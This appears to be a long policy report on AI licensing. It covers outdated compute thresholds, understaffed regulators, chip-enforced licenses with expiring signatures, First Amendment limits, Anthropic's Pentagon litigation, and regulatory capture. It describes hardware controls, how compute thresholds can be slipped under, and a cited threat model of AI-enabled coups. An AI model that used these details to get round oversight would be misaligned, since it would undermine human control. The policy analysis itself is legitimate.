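|---|---|---|
| None (1×) | 10^26 | Never |
| Central estimate (6×) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
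| Highest estimate (50×) | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

An unchanged compute threshold would exempt much stronger models as training methods improve. A developer that stayed just under 10^26 operations in December 2028 could build a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations with today's methods. That is a gain of about 0.6 points on the capability scale, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

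The range is very wide. Ho and colleagues explain that the estimate depends heavily on k, and they distrust the 20-fold annual efficiency gain implied by the newest Llama family. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large models. Still, even a threefold annual gain would make the threshold nine times too high after two years.

Total operations are also an imperfect measure because the largest training run does not always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for its initial training if it had followed the earlier trend, but it used far less. Frontier companies still spend heavily, but the money doesn't go into one enormous training run that a regulator could easily spot. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion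 on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

A legislature could lower the threshold every year, but the law would gradually apply to start-ups and universities too. It could cover companies by revenue and spending, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, but this could miss a small firm that catches up cheaply. Or officials could test capabilities directly, as the National Security Agency does with its hacking benchmark, but they would need a finished or nearly finished model.

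OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers set limits based on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan replied that this leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterward, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company that reached the limit could still do more reinforcement learning.

As a training-compute threshold becomes outdated, it weakens both safety and any state control that depends on it. China's filing system does not have this problem because it covers public chatbots regardless of how much compute their training used.

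### Regulators with too few staff

Even a model that the rule covers may get little review. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 to establish the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter of 2026 was about a thousand times that amount. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 figure is old and CAISI can get help from other agencies. But when CAISI tested a single developer's model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to keep technical staff in Washington for two weeks to answer questions.

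Hiring is hard for the same reason. Ziosi recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. One contributor to that report now works for the California office that receives incident reports, but another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

Suppose an office can finish two reviews a month and receives three applications. After a year, 12 models are waiting, and a new applicant can expect to wait six months. If the law forbids release without approval, the backlog gives officials more leverage, because they can choose whose model to test first and blame the queue for everyone else's delay. A deadline like the one in OpenAI's blueprint would prevent this, but it would reduce safety in the way already described. With or without a deadline, hurried staff are more likely to miss something.

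The CAC was struggling with its backlog in 2024, but by the fall of 2026 it was accepting about two filings a day. A regulator can work at this speed more easily when checking political answers than when looking for unexpected dangers. It can reuse most of its political questions and judge the answers by reading them, but nobody has a complete list of what a new frontier model might be able to do.

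### Licenses enforced by chips

Governments could close several of these gaps by controlling hardware instead of models. Belfield proposes licensing the companies that buy large numbers of chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe chips that could check for a license themselves, though they expect the full design to take several years to develop. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the paper.

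In this design, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, and everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through that processor. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip. Authorities could program the second processor to block certain computations unless it has a valid license. The license is a small file with a digital signature that only the holder of the signing key can produce.

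The license would expire after a fixed time, and the chip would then stop unless an authority had signed a new one. An owner could block a shutdown command by disconnecting the cable, but that would not keep the license from expiring. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The requirement could apply only to very large training runs, to one specific run, or to any use of the chip.

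Internal models, business tools and research projects would need such a license if they ran on these chips. The device could also encrypt a model's weights so that they worked only on other approved chips, which would stop developers from publishing the weights. The rule would cover foreign developers if they bought the chips, but not if their own country made chips without the lock. The device also could not judge what people intend. Searching a program for flaws involves much the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

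The most important question is who would hold the signing keys. The paper leaves this open and describes several options:

- **One government.** Its officials could stop any company that depends on the chips, including one abroad.
- **Any one of several governments.** A developer that one government refused could ask another, so political pressure would be harder to apply, but so would a justified refusal.
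- **A majority of a group of governments.** No single member could use the chips for its own political ends or block a license by itself.
- **All members of the group.** This sounds safest, but it gives every member a veto, and each could ask for a favor before signing.

A chip license would give officials far more leverage than approval of releases does. The company in the earlier example stood to lose $240 million from an eight-week delay to its new model. If its existing products bring in another $200 million a week, eight weeks without a chip license would stop all its sales and cost it $1.84 billion.

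Officials could also use the device to control content. The paper describes rules that let a model run only with particular safeguards in place, and suggests that it may become possible to verify that a developer trained a model to follow a given written constitution. Its examples concern misuse and safety, but a chip could require a filter that removes criticism of the president in the same way. Users could no longer avoid that filter by running the model on their own approved hardware.

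Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse" and suggest limits. Every rule could require approval from several major states, or the chips could verify what their owners did without blocking anything. Designers could also include a "bill of rights", a set of computations that the chip always allows without a license, such as work on small clusters. This would protect ordinary users, but it would become outdated, as a compute threshold would. At sixfold growth per year, a cluster too small to be dangerous today could do 36 times as much in two years, and the authorities could not reliably force owners to install a stricter version of the bill of rights.

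### Whether licensing is feasible at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that governments could not enforce a licensing requirement. Malicious developers would ignore it. Monitoring data centers might catch some of them, but as training gets cheaper, officials would have to monitor more computers in more countries. The know-how is already widespread. Licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but they wrote that it would still require extraordinary powers and would gain a few years at most.

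Their evidence came from the time of GPT-4. Training Falcon, then one of the best open models, took fewer than 400 chips and two months, and they estimated the cost at under $1 million. They also noted that the compute needed to train an image classifier of a given quality fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That is a factor of only about 1.7 a year, so their argument is stronger if Ho and colleagues' higher central estimate is closer to the truth for language models.

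The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. With a sixfold gain in efficiency as well, a quarter's new chips could train about 15 times as many models of a given capability as those sold a year earlier. backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, and another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier to run than people had assumed.

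The argument is convincing for any fixed level of capability but weaker for the frontier, which keeps advancing and where a few visible companies still do most of the development. Anthropic, for example, could not have ignored the Commerce Department's letter in June. A delay of months or a few years also has some value if people use it to prepare, although a government would then have to present the license as a way to gain time rather than as lasting protection.

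Chip licenses would address the objection that bad actors can ignore the law, because licensed hardware would not run without a signature. But they would do so by creating the kind of extraordinary power that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about, and they would not affect chips that people already own.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that licensing cannot contain dangerous AI, a government could still use it for political control. It can enforce licenses on the largest chatbots, as China does, without finding every hidden training run. That could give officials a say in what chatbots tell most people.

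## How far can courts limit AI licensing?

American courts would probably strike down a license that openly depended on a chatbot's political opinions. They would find it much harder to stop officials who used a real security review to get the same result, and they can do very little when a developer agrees to what officials ask.

### Permits for speech

A prior restraint is an official bar on speech before it takes place. American judges distrust it more than punishment afterward, for reasons close to Milton's. A jury can decide whether a published article did any harm, but a censor has to guess, and readers never find out what they missed. Since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court has presumed that such bars are unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher,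 the test from that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

The government has passed a test like this at least once, in 1979, when a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

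Permit systems face a different test, because a speaker can go ahead once an official agrees. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction, even though the state conceded that the film would have passed. If Maryland's censors rejected a film, the exhibitor had to sue, and in an earlier case it had taken six months to win. The Court held that a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either approve a film or go to court. There the censor must prove that the law allows a ban, and the court must rule quickly.

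The case for this rule is that delay can suppress speech as effectively as refusal, since most exhibitors would rather drop a film than fight for it. The rule would also remove much of the leverage that officials get from delay, because they could no longer just leave an application undecided. But the government might have to prove within weeks that a model is dangerous, when its testers barely understand it.

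*Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio city ordinance that gave the mayor discretion over which newspapers could put newsracks on public sidewalks, and allowed any conditions the mayor thought necessary and reasonable. A Cleveland newspaper, the *Plain Dealer*, challenged the ordinance without applying for a permit, and the Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that it could. The majority reasoned that a newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage of the mayor without being asked, and that a judge reviewing a single refusal cannot easily tell a fair decision from a political one. The ruling lets a company challenge a vague permit law before officials have abused it. The dissenters replied that nobody has a constitutional right to put a newsrack on city property. A government defending an AI license could make a similar argument about model weights.

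Officials can also suppress speech without a permit system. Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, urged insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that Vullo had also privately offered to go easier on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct would violate the First Amendment, because officials may not threaten a company to suppress someone's speech. To decide whether a request is a threat, judges consider the official's tone and legal power, how the company understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

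### Is an AI model speech?

These rules help a developer only if a license restricts speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a chatbot's answers count as speech.

The closest cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so anyone who wanted to publish it online needed an export license. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He sued, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 and found that the licensing rules lacked the safeguards from *Freedman*. But the court withdrew its decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding precedent.

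Later courts have often accepted that code can express ideas but still upheld restrictions on it, because the restrictions targeted what the code does. In 2008, for example, a judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions.

Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They think courts probably won't protect weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to explain an idea to another person. A model's answers are probably protected as the speech of the person using it. Americans also have a right to receive speech, which the Supreme Court has applied even to Communist propaganda mailed from abroad. The answers can therefore be protected even if the model has no rights of its own.

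A government could regulate model weights more freely if they are not speech, but that would not help it much if it refused licenses because of what models say. Suppose a regulator approves a model only if it will not explain how to make a nerve agent. The condition depends on content, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the rule to serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could win such a case. They point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. If the regulator instead required the model to praise the president's economic policy, the government could show no comparable interest, and a court would almost certainly strike down the condition.

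Many safety tests are harder to classify. A test of whether a model can break into a network measures what the model does, so the government would only have to show that the test serves an important interest. But testers usually judge a language model by reading its text, and training that makes a model safer can also shift its political answers by accident. A developer could argue that such a test restricts speech, and a court might agree.

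### Training, release and access

A well-drafted licensing law may face bigger obstacles than the First Amendment. Mark and Scher conclude that the government could require approval before a developer publishes weights or opens access through an interface, if the law sets clear standards, requires quick decisions, gives developers access to the courts, and makes the government justify a refusal. They are more doubtful about a law that made AI research secret, which would work like the ban in the *Progressive* case.

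Administrative law is a larger problem for a government that wants to act quickly. Courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency could not make power companies shift from coal to other sources. Two years later it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. According to Mark and Scher, no agency has clear authority to license the training or release of frontier models, or access to them. An agency that issued a general licensing rule under current law would probably lose in court.

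Even with a new statute, the usual procedure is slow. A major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days in public comment and another 90 days in final review, which adds about eight months to the time it takes to write. Getting clearance to send developers a standard questionnaire can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from public comment and White House review. That would help keep the tests up to date, but it would also let officials change the criteria with little warning, so developers could not count on even clear standards staying the same.

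Due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away, protects license holders better than applicants. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. A developer could expect a similar hearing before losing a license, except in an emergency, just as officials may seize spoiled food before hearing from its owner. But a developer has a much weaker claim to a license it hopes to get, particularly for a model it has not yet trained. Mark and Scher suggest that licenses expire unless renewed, so that the government does not take on an indefinite obligation. This would also give officials new leverage over developers at every renewal.

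A developer could also bring a constitutional claim if officials used their leverage to make demands of it that they did not make of its rivals, but such a claim would rarely succeed. In 2000, the Supreme Court ruled that Grace Olech could sue an Illinois village for unequal treatment as a "class of one". The village had agreed to connect her home to the water supply only if it got a 33-foot easement over her land, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. A developer making the same argument would first have to find out what officials had asked of its rivals. It would then have to show that officials had no rational reason for the difference, which Mark and Scher consider highly unlikely.

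### Statutes, existing powers and requests

A licensing statute would be easier to challenge in court than any other source of power, though it would probably be the hardest to defeat. The statute would be public, courts could review the decisions officials made under it, and a company could challenge vague criteria before applying for a license, as the *Plain Dealer* did.

Officials have less power under existing laws, though they have more room to improvise. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written before President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, concluded that current laws could not support a complete licensing system but could support parts of one. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, a president could in theory reserve scarce chips for companies that met certain conditions. The memo considered this unlikely because no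 president had used the Act's allocation power since the Cold War. Mark and Scher are more skeptical of using the Act for licensing, because Congress wrote it to secure the supply of goods the country needs, and a licensing system would keep a product from the public.

Export controls are better suited to the purpose because they already work through licenses. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs one, as it did with Fable 5 in June, and showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But LawAI notes that the rules generally do not cover software already available to everyone, so they are a poor tool against open-weight models.

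The export-control statute also exempts most of the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The Anthropic customer that sued over the June order made the first of these arguments. But the department lifted the controls after 18 days, and judges are often reluctant to rule on a restriction that has ended.

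A request with no statute behind it has the weakest legal basis but is the hardest to challenge. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed without an order, so it had nothing to appeal. *Vullo* covers informal threats, but OpenAI would have had to tell a court that it felt threatened. It had publicly given a different reason for agreeing, which a judge would probably have believed.

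Customers cannot easily sue in the company's place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. Someone who suspects that a chatbot avoids a subject because an official privately called the company would find this even harder to prove.

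The government can also encourage companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act lets a president approve voluntary agreements among companies and protects those companies from antitrust suits over them. LawAI suggested that developers could use such agreements to create a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime" without new legislation.

### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of how judges treat government pressure on an AI developer, although it concerns military contracts rather than the release of a model. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label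 it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March. It rested on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

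In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and ruled for the company on most claims in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concludes that officials retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and gave it no chance to respond. According to the order, their entire justification was a four-page memo, written after they had announced two of the three measures. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company has no access to the models once the Pentagon has installed them, and the government stopped defending that claim. The day after the designation became final, the official who had written the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

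The Pentagon argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly, and that a future version of Claude could contain changes that are hard to detect. It had more success with this argument at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews designations under the other statute. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, though the judges acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). They gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during an armed conflict than to one company's financial losses.

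On September 25 the court ruled 2 to 1 that the government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

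The decision worried other companies too. CCIA, a technology trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it had left contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

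On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

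A developer that could not get a license would have a stronger case than Anthropic in one respect. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government has much less freedom to stop a company from selling to everyone else. Lin relied on this distinction when she held that the boycott went far beyond an ordinary contract decision. But the appeals court held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Judges who take that view would probably accept an official's finding that a model was too dangerous to release.

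Lin's ruling also shows why informal action is hard to challenge in court. Anthropic claimed that federal agencies had cut ties with it without legal authority. The claim failed against five of them, including the Commerce Department, because they had taken steps to drop Claude without clearly making a final decision. A phone call asking a developer to wait is even further from a final decision. But Anthropic won its free-speech claim against the same five agencies, so a company with good evidence of retaliation can win even without a final decision.

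### Stalled filings in China

A Chinese developer whose filing stalls has fewer options. Chinese law lets companies sue an agency that fails to act on an application, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can reply that the filing is still incomplete. Chinese courts cannot strike down the CAC's rules, and they seem very unlikely to order the agency to accept a chatbot whose answers the Communist Party considers subversive.

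### When judges would defer

A general permit system that no statute authorizes would probably fail quickly in an American court, even if officials invoked national security. The government would have to identify the law that gave it this power, and recent Supreme Court decisions leave little room for creative readings of existing statutes. The ABC case suggests that judges will sometimes intervene even when an agency has a licensing statute and has not yet refused anything.

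An order against one model, under a law that gives the executive wide discretion, is much more likely to survive, at least for the few weeks that matter most. Lin acted in 17 days, which is fast for a federal court. If Anthropic had sued on the day the June export controls were ordered and won just as fast, the controls would have ended about one day sooner.

Lin also had unusually good evidence of the officials' motives. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in the post where he cut it off, and Hegseth accused it of arrogance when he announced the boycott. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. A judge would have much less evidence of motive if an official delayed a model without public comment and cited a classified test.

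## Does safety licensing give power to the state or to firms?

A safety license gives the state power over developers, but it may also help the largest developers against their rivals. In a country whose officials can already stop a release, it may add less to the state's power than it seems to. The argument that licensing mainly strengthens the state has five premises:

1. If developers need approval before release, officials can veto a model.
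2. Officials will use the veto for purposes other than safety.
3. Courts, legislatures and markets will not stop them.
4. Without a licensing law, the state would have less power over releases.
5. The state's gain comes at the firms' expense.

Most of the public debate is about whether officials would abuse the veto. Premises 4 and 5 are the weakest, but they get less attention.

### Premise 1: approval creates a veto

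This is close to true by definition, since a procedure is not a license if officials cannot refuse. The argument therefore does not apply to plans like OpenAI's, in which the government would test models but could not block them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted by Encode, prefers that kind of arrangement. For example, the federal cybersecurity agency would have benefited from seeing Mythos early, which does not require a veto.

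A veto is also limited, because an official can keep a model from the public but cannot make a company build a different one. To change what a model does, the official has to trade approval for concessions. Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, says that developers earn back the cost of training a frontier model in its first few months on sale, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. If he is right, even a short delay costs developers enough to give officials a lot of bargaining power.

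### Premise 2: officials will use the veto beyond safety

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how the purpose of licensing could shift: one administration could ask a developer to prove that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later one could ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. China, which Loesel cites as the precedent, aimed its rules at public opinion from the beginning, so it isn't an example of a safety power becoming political. The warning does apply to China's procedure, which officials tightened without amending the rules.

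The Center for Data Innovation gives a closer American example. Former national security officials must submit their books to the government before publication so that reviewers can remove secrets. This narrow process has led to years of disputes over delays and over cuts to legitimate speech.

Officials could also misuse a veto without changing a model's answers. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly gives early access to a new model to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case.

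Officials can also misuse licensing power without acting in bad faith. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball describes how officials judging the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026 had to decide a technical question with little time, limited technical background and "a set of political prejudices" about Anthropic. An official in that position can sincerely believe that a disliked company's model is more dangerous than a similar one from a friendlier company.

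The premise is still too strong. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have mostly used their vetoes for the intended purpose, though the Federal Communications Commission recently has not. A more defensible claim is that some officials will eventually misuse an AI veto, and that they are most likely to do so if the criteria are secret or concern the content of a model's output.

### Premise 3: other checks will not stop them

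During the dispute over Fable 5, the Supreme Court weakened a check on presidential power, ruling 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ben Rossen as saying that Congress could create a commission to license training runs and restrict releases, but could no longer protect the commissioners from dismissal. A president could therefore replace commissioners who refused to hold back a model.

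Other checks remain. Courts can act against retaliation, as the ABC case showed, and the new Congress can hold hearings from January. Developers also have some power, since industry pressure shortened the government's review period. Economic pressure may be the strongest check. In June, Ball warned that limiting frontier models to about 100 approved companies would "break the AI industry within three to six months", because nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve so few customers. The government lifted its restrictions within three weeks, so the prediction was not tested, but officials had good reason to take the economic risk seriously.

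These checks seem to limit how long officials can hold back a model more than whether they can do so. They protect developers against a permanent ban, but they are much less useful to a developer whose model officials want to delay until after an election, or to one that would rather change a few of its model's answers than lose a month of sales.

### Premise 4: the state would have less power without a license

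The American events of 2026 are strong evidence against this premise. The United States had no licensing law, yet the government took one company's models off the market and got another to limit a launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. It also cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Anthropic could not have met that condition by making the model safer.

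Informal approval also gave Anthropic no protection. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic had cooperated with a review and still lost the model three days after launch. A statutory license, by contrast, normally lets its holder sell the product until the authority follows a set procedure to revoke it.

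Ball objects to this lack of rules. *Leviathan Waking* describes an imaginary country that boasts of having no drug regulator and offers companies a voluntary safety review. One company skips the review and releases its drug. A few patients are hospitalized, and the government bans the drug indefinitely, without making clear whether it wants a fix for the side effect or an apology. Ball argues that a government can go from almost no regulation to extreme caution in weeks if no law sets out what it should do in between.

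At the time, Ball thought every frontier developer needed "an explicit green light" from the government, whatever the executive order said. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get one. A column republished by MEXC quotes Ball's shorter version, that "AI is licensed now" and the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

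Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, uses the FDA to show how a statute can protect a company, though he does not ask for an FDA for AI. The law lists the grounds on which the agency may reject a drug. The agency must explain its objections in writing, and the manufacturer can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball wants Congress to pass a law that would restrain the government as well as the industry.

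Some strong opponents of licensing agree that informal vetting is worse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects any vetting system to bring favoritism and political abuse, and accuses the FDA of ordering extra reviews for political reasons. But Londoño argues that a formal regulator at least has to give technical reasons and answer to Congress, while a company can hardly dispute a decision made in private talks.

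The main reply is that a statute would make the power permanent. An informal practice depends on the people running it, and the next president might drop it. Loesel warns that each new administration would inherit a licensing agency's budget, staff and procedures. Laws without an expiration date tend to stay on the books, according to a Lawfare article on state AI laws. Ball shares some of this worry and told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the big danger was to "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic".

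But informal powers can last too. The export-control statute has no expiration date, and any future commerce secretary can cite the June letter as a precedent. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), Kristian Stout, the center's director of innovation policy, mostly praised the June order but feared that even its voluntary review could give future administrations too much leverage. Existing powers may also grow. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to American technology. Although it is not a licensing law, the bill would, if enacted, strengthen the legal basis for orders like the one against Fable 5.

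A licensing law would still affect many more releases than emergency powers do. Suppose companies release 20 frontier models a year. Without a licensing law, officials delay two of them by three weeks each, or 42 days in total. With a license and a fixed 30-day review, all 20 models wait, for a total of 600 days. The license causes about 14 times as much delay, but because the review period is fixed, officials cannot offer anyone a shorter wait or threaten a longer one. Without the law, officials choose which models to delay and for how long, and the developers of the other 18 know that theirs could have been chosen instead. If the statute lets officials extend a review whenever they like, however, they have this discretion as well as the power to delay every model.

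Much therefore depends on whether the statute replaces the informal powers, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act was partly meant to do, or only adds to them. If it only adds to them, officials could still approve a model in March and shut it down by export letter in April.

The premise is more accurate in a country whose officials have few other tools. In India, for example, a licensing statute would have given the information technology ministry the power it tried and failed to assert in 2024. In the United States, the premise is probably true for most models and largely false for the few that alarm the security agencies.

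### Premise 5: the firms lose what the state gains

A licensing rule that raises every developer's costs can still help one that can afford them more easily than its rivals. Officials and companies can also both gain power over people who had no part in making the rule. It is therefore doubtful that firms can be treated as a single group, or power as a fixed amount.

### Firms may gain by keeping rivals out

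In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. These companies would have great influence over which opinions people consider acceptable, because most people would be talking to the same few chatbots. A security flaw in one model would expose thousands of apps. A job applicant might be rejected everywhere because every employer used the same screening tool. The license holders would also gain authority in debates about regulation, since they could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand what the models can do.

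Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates, can happen even if nobody intends it. Suppose each review costs a developer $20 million in testing, lawyers and staff time. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. AEI's 2026 *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* made a similar point about the cost of complying before release.

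Big developers also help write the rules. OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders and the Great American AI Act began to circulate. The Washington Examiner reported that two union presidents, Randi Weingarten and Sara Nelson, called that draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" because it would block state laws. The draft contained no license, though, so it is better evidence of the industry's influence than of the effects of licensing.

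David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* suggests that even the order against Fable 5 might serve such a strategy, because Anthropic could now propose formal licensing as the reasonable alternative. That is possible, but the theory is hard to disprove if it counts even the loss of Anthropic's best product as a success for the company.

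The capture argument is also weaker at the frontier than it was in 2023. A $20 million review will not stop a company that spends billions of dollars on computing every quarter, and a start-up without those billions could not have built the model anyway. The cost matters more to companies just behind the leaders and to developers of open-weight models. A law could exempt most small companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier rules to companies that spend heavily on AI research, and estimates that there are five to ten of these in the United States. This would lower the barrier for newcomers, but it would also give officials a short list of companies to pressure.

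In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) applies the capture argument to the informal system. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the jailbreak findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted within about a day without publishing any independent check of them. Rasser concludes that outcomes now depend on "which chief executive has which secretary’s cell phone number". Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computers, so it had reason to be careful and was probably not simply attacking a rival. But a company with worse motives could use the same route.

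### State and leading firms may gain together

Heath argues instead that officials and the leading companies both gain while the public loses. Heath borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who used it to describe a state's ability to control other people's access to crucial points in a network. In Heath's "Chokepoint State", the government organizes itself around such points to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules.

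The June order fits this description. It does not define the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model, and it directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" without mentioning anyone else. Heath argues that the leading companies can use the state's authority to look responsible while they keep out competitors. Companies confident of their access to officials may prefer private deals to a clear statute. The law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to contact agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

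Ball reaches a similar conclusion about access from the political right. According to SmarterX, Ball argues that bad outcomes become more likely when only a narrow group can use frontier AI, because that group already includes the most powerful people and companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) supports part of this argument. It lists exclusive access to advanced AI as one of the main ways a small group in a government or company could take over a state. When a license stops a public release, the developer still has the model, and the agency that tested it may have it too. Releasing a model that can break into banks is a dangerous way to widen access. Legislators, courts and outside evaluators could be given access instead.

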